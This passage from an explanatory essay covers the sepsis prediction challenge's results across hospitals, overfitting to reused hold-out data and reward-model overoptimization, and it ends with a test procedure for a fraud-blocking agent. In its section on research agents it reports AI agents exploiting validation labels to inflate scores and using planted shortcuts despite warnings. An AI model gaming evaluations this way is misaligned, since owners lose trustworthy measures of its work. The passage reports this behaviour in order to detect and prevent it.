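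| No alarm | 0 until six hours before onset, then falls to −2 three hours after it | 0 |

An alarm more than 12 hours early also brought a small penalty. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) uses the same scoring system. Six hours before onset, an alarm is worth 1 more than silence if the patient is developing sepsis and 0.05 less if not, so the break-even probability of sepsis is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. Three hours after onset, an alarm is worth 2 more than silence if the patient has sepsis, and the break-even probability is 2.4% (both probabilities calculated here).

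The organisers then rescaled the total so that an algorithm that never raises an alarm scores 0 and the best possible one scores 1. By this measure, a hospital would do better to switch off any algorithm with a negative score.

In the official phase, 104 teams submitted 853 entries, of which 430 entries from 88 teams ran successfully. A team could have up to ten entries scored, but only on hidden patients from hospital A. It then nominated one entry, which the organisers ran once on all the hidden data. Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, list the scores of all 88 nominated entries, including these:

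| Entry | A, training data | A, new patients | B, new patients | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0.541 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| 2nd place | 0.501 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| 3rd place | 0.680 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| 4th place | 0.642 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| 5th place | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |
| 11th place | 0.424 | 0.382 | 0.335 | 0.048 |
| Organisers' simple example | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.044 |
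| 55th place | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.193 |
| 64th place | 0.756 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.046 |

*Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues, 2024) reported that the top five teams all scored below zero at the hidden hospital, C, and the organisers' figures confirm it. Of all 88 entries, 74 scored below zero there, two scored exactly zero and 12 scored above zero. The winner's overall score was still 0.360, evidently because patients from A and B dominated the total.

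The 64th-placed entry lost almost all of its score on new patients from the same hospitals, which makes it a clear case of memorisation. The winning entry lost only a fifth of its score on those patients but failed at the next step.

The best entry at hospital C did poorly at A and B. It used reinforcement learning, judging by the title of its team's paper. Some of its lead at C may be luck, as it is the best of 88. The 11th-placed entry is more encouraging because it scored above zero at every hospital, but nobody could have picked it out using the scores from A and B. The next table shows this with rank correlations, which measure how similar the algorithms' rankings are at two hospitals.

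| Hospitals compared | Utility score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.949 | 0.973 |
| A and C | −0.033 | 0.938 |
| B and C | 0.013 | 0.947 |

An algorithm's utility rank at A or B did not help predict its utility rank at C, but its AUROC rank was almost the same at C.

### Why decisions travelled worse than rankings

AUROC depends only on how an algorithm orders patients by risk. The utility score depends on its yes-or-no decisions, which usually come from comparing the predicted risk with a fixed cut-off. Reyna and colleagues document the difference between the two measures but don't establish its cause, so the explanation that follows is an inference.

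Suppose the risk scores at a new hospital are all somewhat higher, perhaps because its patients are older. Their order hasn't changed, but more of them now exceed the cut-off. The earlier payment curve, TPR = FPR^0.2, has an AUROC of 0.83 wherever the cut-off lies. But if a similar shift in scores made an agent on that curve block 32.2% of honest money instead of 1.8%, its true gain would fall from 0.36 to −0.80.

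*Early Detection of Sepsis using Ensemblers* (2020) reports results that fit this pattern. The F-measure in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Hospital | AUROC | Accuracy | F-measure | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.579 | 92.9% | 0.171 | 0.274 |
| B | 0.621 | 92.8% | 0.120 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.626 | 76.5% | 0.036 | −0.246 |

Accuracy and F-measure together give a rough estimate of how often the algorithm raised an alarm and how often its alarms were right. At hospital A, it raised an alarm in at most 8% of hours, and at least 9% of its alarms were right. At hospital C, it raised an alarm in roughly 23% of hours, and only about 2% were right. Because 2% is below the break-even range of 2.4% to 4.8%, the alarms at C cost more than they gained, although the algorithm ranked patients no worse than before.

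This would be worse if sepsis were rarer at the new hospital, because the same false-positive rate would produce more false alarms for each true one.

Reyna and Clifford's remedy, which combined several of the algorithms by vote, also fits the explanation. For hospital C, they required all but one of the chosen models to agree before raising an alarm, a rule they set without using C's utility scores. The combination did modestly better than the individual algorithms at all three hospitals. This may be because it raised fewer alarms, though combining models also changes the ranking of patients.

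Another possible cause is that the algorithms learned the habits of hospitals A and B. Clifford (2020) warns in *The Future AI in Healthcare* that many medical models use missing test results and length of stay, which reflect how staff behave as well as how ill the patient is. The fifth-placed team's paper is titled *Utilizing Informative Missingness for Early Prediction of Sepsis*. Reyna and Clifford also concede that hospital C may have differed so much from A and B that no algorithm could have performed well there without data from it.

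An owner who moves an agent to a new market can choose a new cut-off using a small sample of local cases, which is much less work than retraining. A new cut-off is especially important when the agent's outputs aren't calibrated probabilities. The sepsis model in *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* worked best with a cut-off of 0.3, far above the break-even range, so its outputs were probably not calibrated, and the same cut-off may correspond to a different level of risk elsewhere.

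A new cut-off won't always be enough. The Chagas score in effect set a new one at each site by taking the top 5% of patients, and the median still fell by 64% on the third source. A change of site can also reverse which model is better. Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt a published neural network for predicting heart disease and compared it with logistic regression, a much simpler method. The network was more accurate on the original hospital's data (90% against 87%) but less accurate on data from other sites (70% against 74%).

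### Extra looks at the hidden data

The sepsis organisers noticed that several apparently separate teams had exactly the same score. They compared the teams' code, email addresses, names and GitHub accounts, and found several forbidden collaborations. PhysioNet's final ranking lists five teams as disqualified for submitting code substantially similar to another team's.

People can evade the limit on entries by collaborating secretly. The limit matters because people can learn a little about the hidden answers from every score. Suppose a hold-out set contains 1,000 cases, half of them positive. A team submits 200 sets of coin-toss answers, keeps the roughly 100 that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer for each case. These majority answers will score about 60% on the hold-out set (calculated here), but only 50% on new cases.

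Two proposals from 2015 slow this kind of overfitting to the hold-out data. Blum and Hardt's Ladder gives a team a new score only when an entry clearly beats its previous best, so the coin-tossing team would learn almost nothing from most of its entries. Dwork and colleagues' reusable hold-out computes each result on both the training data and the hold-out data. If the two nearly agree, the analyst receives the training result, which reveals very little about the hold-out set; otherwise, the analyst receives the hold-out result with random noise added.

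*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter Ladder that returns only "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 hold-out cases, 50 entries and at most seven improvements, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the first model's accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of its measured value and the seventh's within 4.7 points. The guarantee is weaker when positives are rare. For a fraud system's recall on the 825 frauds in eBay's shorter test, the same formula gives margins of 5.8 and 11.6 points. These margins apply to recall by count, and a few large payments would make dollar recall even less certain.

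Reusing test data often does much less damage in practice than theory allows. Bertran and colleagues cite studies of new test sets and competition leaderboards, which found that improvements on heavily reused benchmarks largely carried over to fresh data. The sepsis results are consistent with this. Teams could test repeatedly on hidden patients from A but only once on those from B, yet the top five averaged 0.417 at A and 0.407 at B. They had also scored slightly higher at A on the training data, so the repeated tests had no clear effect.

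### When AI agents do the searching

AI research agents can now write, train and compare many models for a company in a day, and they normally choose among them by validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of such agents that seemed to show serious overfitting. In that study, when the researchers picked each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score, the share of submissions that won a medal in data-science competitions rose by 9 to 13 percentage points.

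This comparison exaggerates overfitting. Choosing agents by test score would improve the result even if none had overfitted, because it picks whichever candidate happened to do well on the test.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who built AIRA2 at Meta, argue that noisy evaluation caused most of the problem. Earlier agents often calculated their own scores, sometimes with bugs that inflated them, and they evaluated different candidates on different random splits of the data. AIRA2 uses one fixed split. The agent trains on 80% of the labeled data, a separate program scores each candidate on a hidden 10%, and the final choice is based on another hidden 10%. Longer searches had previously tended to stall or get worse, but on 30 competitions AIRA2's average position rose from better than 81.5% of entrants after 24 hours to better than 83.1% after 72 hours.

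Bertran and colleagues tested overfitting more directly, using agents built on Claude and eight datasets. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores. Another program then summarised its strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (word fragments), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result using only this prompt and the training data. A prompt that short can describe a method but can include little about the quirks of the validation set. The fresh agents largely matched the original performance at 32 tokens, which suggests that the gains were real.

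When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints had a validation result more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. These false gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt. As a test for cheating, this method flagged every checkpoint where the agent had exploited the validation data and 9% of those where it had not.

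Ordinary searching therefore seems to make a validation set less reliable slowly, while an agent that can see the labels and optimizes for a high score can quickly make it useless. Agents in *BAITBENCH* often used planted shortcuts even after a warning, which suggests that an owner shouldn't rely on instructions alone. Keeping the labels on a separate machine is safer.

*FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, defines the gap between validation and test scores both with and without its sign. A positive gap suggests overfitting, and a negative one suggests that the test data are harder. The unsigned gap can't distinguish between the two.

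A research agent can also become too specialised in the benchmark its developers used to improve it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) checks for this by taking agents selected on one benchmark and scoring them on four others, including weather forecasting. A fraud team could similarly develop its training method on one country's payments and test it on another's.

### Comparing the proxy with a gold reward

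To see when a proxy stops being useful, an owner needs to measure the goal alongside it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They had this model label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a language model's answers for a smaller model's score.

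The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell. When the researchers simply picked the best of n answers by proxy score, the improvement in gold reward fitted the formula

d·(α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d·(α − β·log d), which also rises and then falls.

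Later experiments with language models, including those by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, found similar declines, though not in every model. A gold reward is usually a proxy too, so these experiments show when two measures diverge. That is useful only if the gold reward is much closer to the goal than the other measure.

A payment company could use full investigations of a few hundred cases as its gold measure and chargebacks as its proxy. It would have to avoid using the investigated cases to train agents or choose between them, because otherwise it would be optimising for those cases too.

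### A test procedure

Before training begins, the owner should set aside three sets of payments: one from the training period, one from a later period and, if possible, one from another market. The owner should also choose the cut-off and the measures before looking at any results. The five steps below then expose different failures.

1. Report counts beside dollars. This exposes an agent that refuses many people in order to stop a few large frauds, as agent C did in the earlier example of a thousand payments.

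2. Drop the largest transactions and calculate the score again. This exposes a result that depends on a handful of payments. Without the single $5,000 fraud, agent A's score falls from 5,000 to 0 and agent C's from 1,000 to −4,000, while agent B still scores 1,000. An owner who cares most about large losses may still prefer A, but should know that its lead rests on one case.

3. Vary the weights. This exposes a ranking that depends on a guessed price. Lombardo and colleagues suggest averaging a classifier's score over the plausible weights, but the point at which the ranking changes is often more informative. In their example of 100 cases, the classifier that catches 15 of 20 positives beats the one that never raises an alarm if a miss costs more than twice as much as a false alarm. If only 2% of cases were positive and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to cost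 more than 24.5 times as much.

4. Plot measures of the goal against training time. This exposes a proxy that keeps rising after the goal has started to fall. The owner saves a copy of the agent at regular intervals and records the number of honest customers refused, the number of fraud victims and the total cost at the best available prices. The plot should also include the result of passing every payment, as a baseline. If the owner uses the plot to choose which copy to keep, the final test needs different data.

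5. Let a small random share of suspect payments through. This exposes wrongly blocked payments, whose true labels the owner would otherwise never learn. Suppose an agent blocks 10,000 payments a month, worth $100 each, and the owner passes a random 2% of them. If 60 of those 200 payments turn out to be fraudulent, the agent's precision is about 30%, give or take six percentage points. It is therefore refusing roughly $700,000 of honest payments a month, and finding this out costs about $6,000 in fraud.

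The owner can limit the cost of the last step by passing large payments less often and giving each one more weight in the estimate. A payment passed with 2% probability counts 50 times, and one passed with 0.2% probability counts 500 times. The owner should make the random draw once per card, not once per attempt. Otherwise, at 2%, a thief who tries five times has nearly a 10% chance of getting through.
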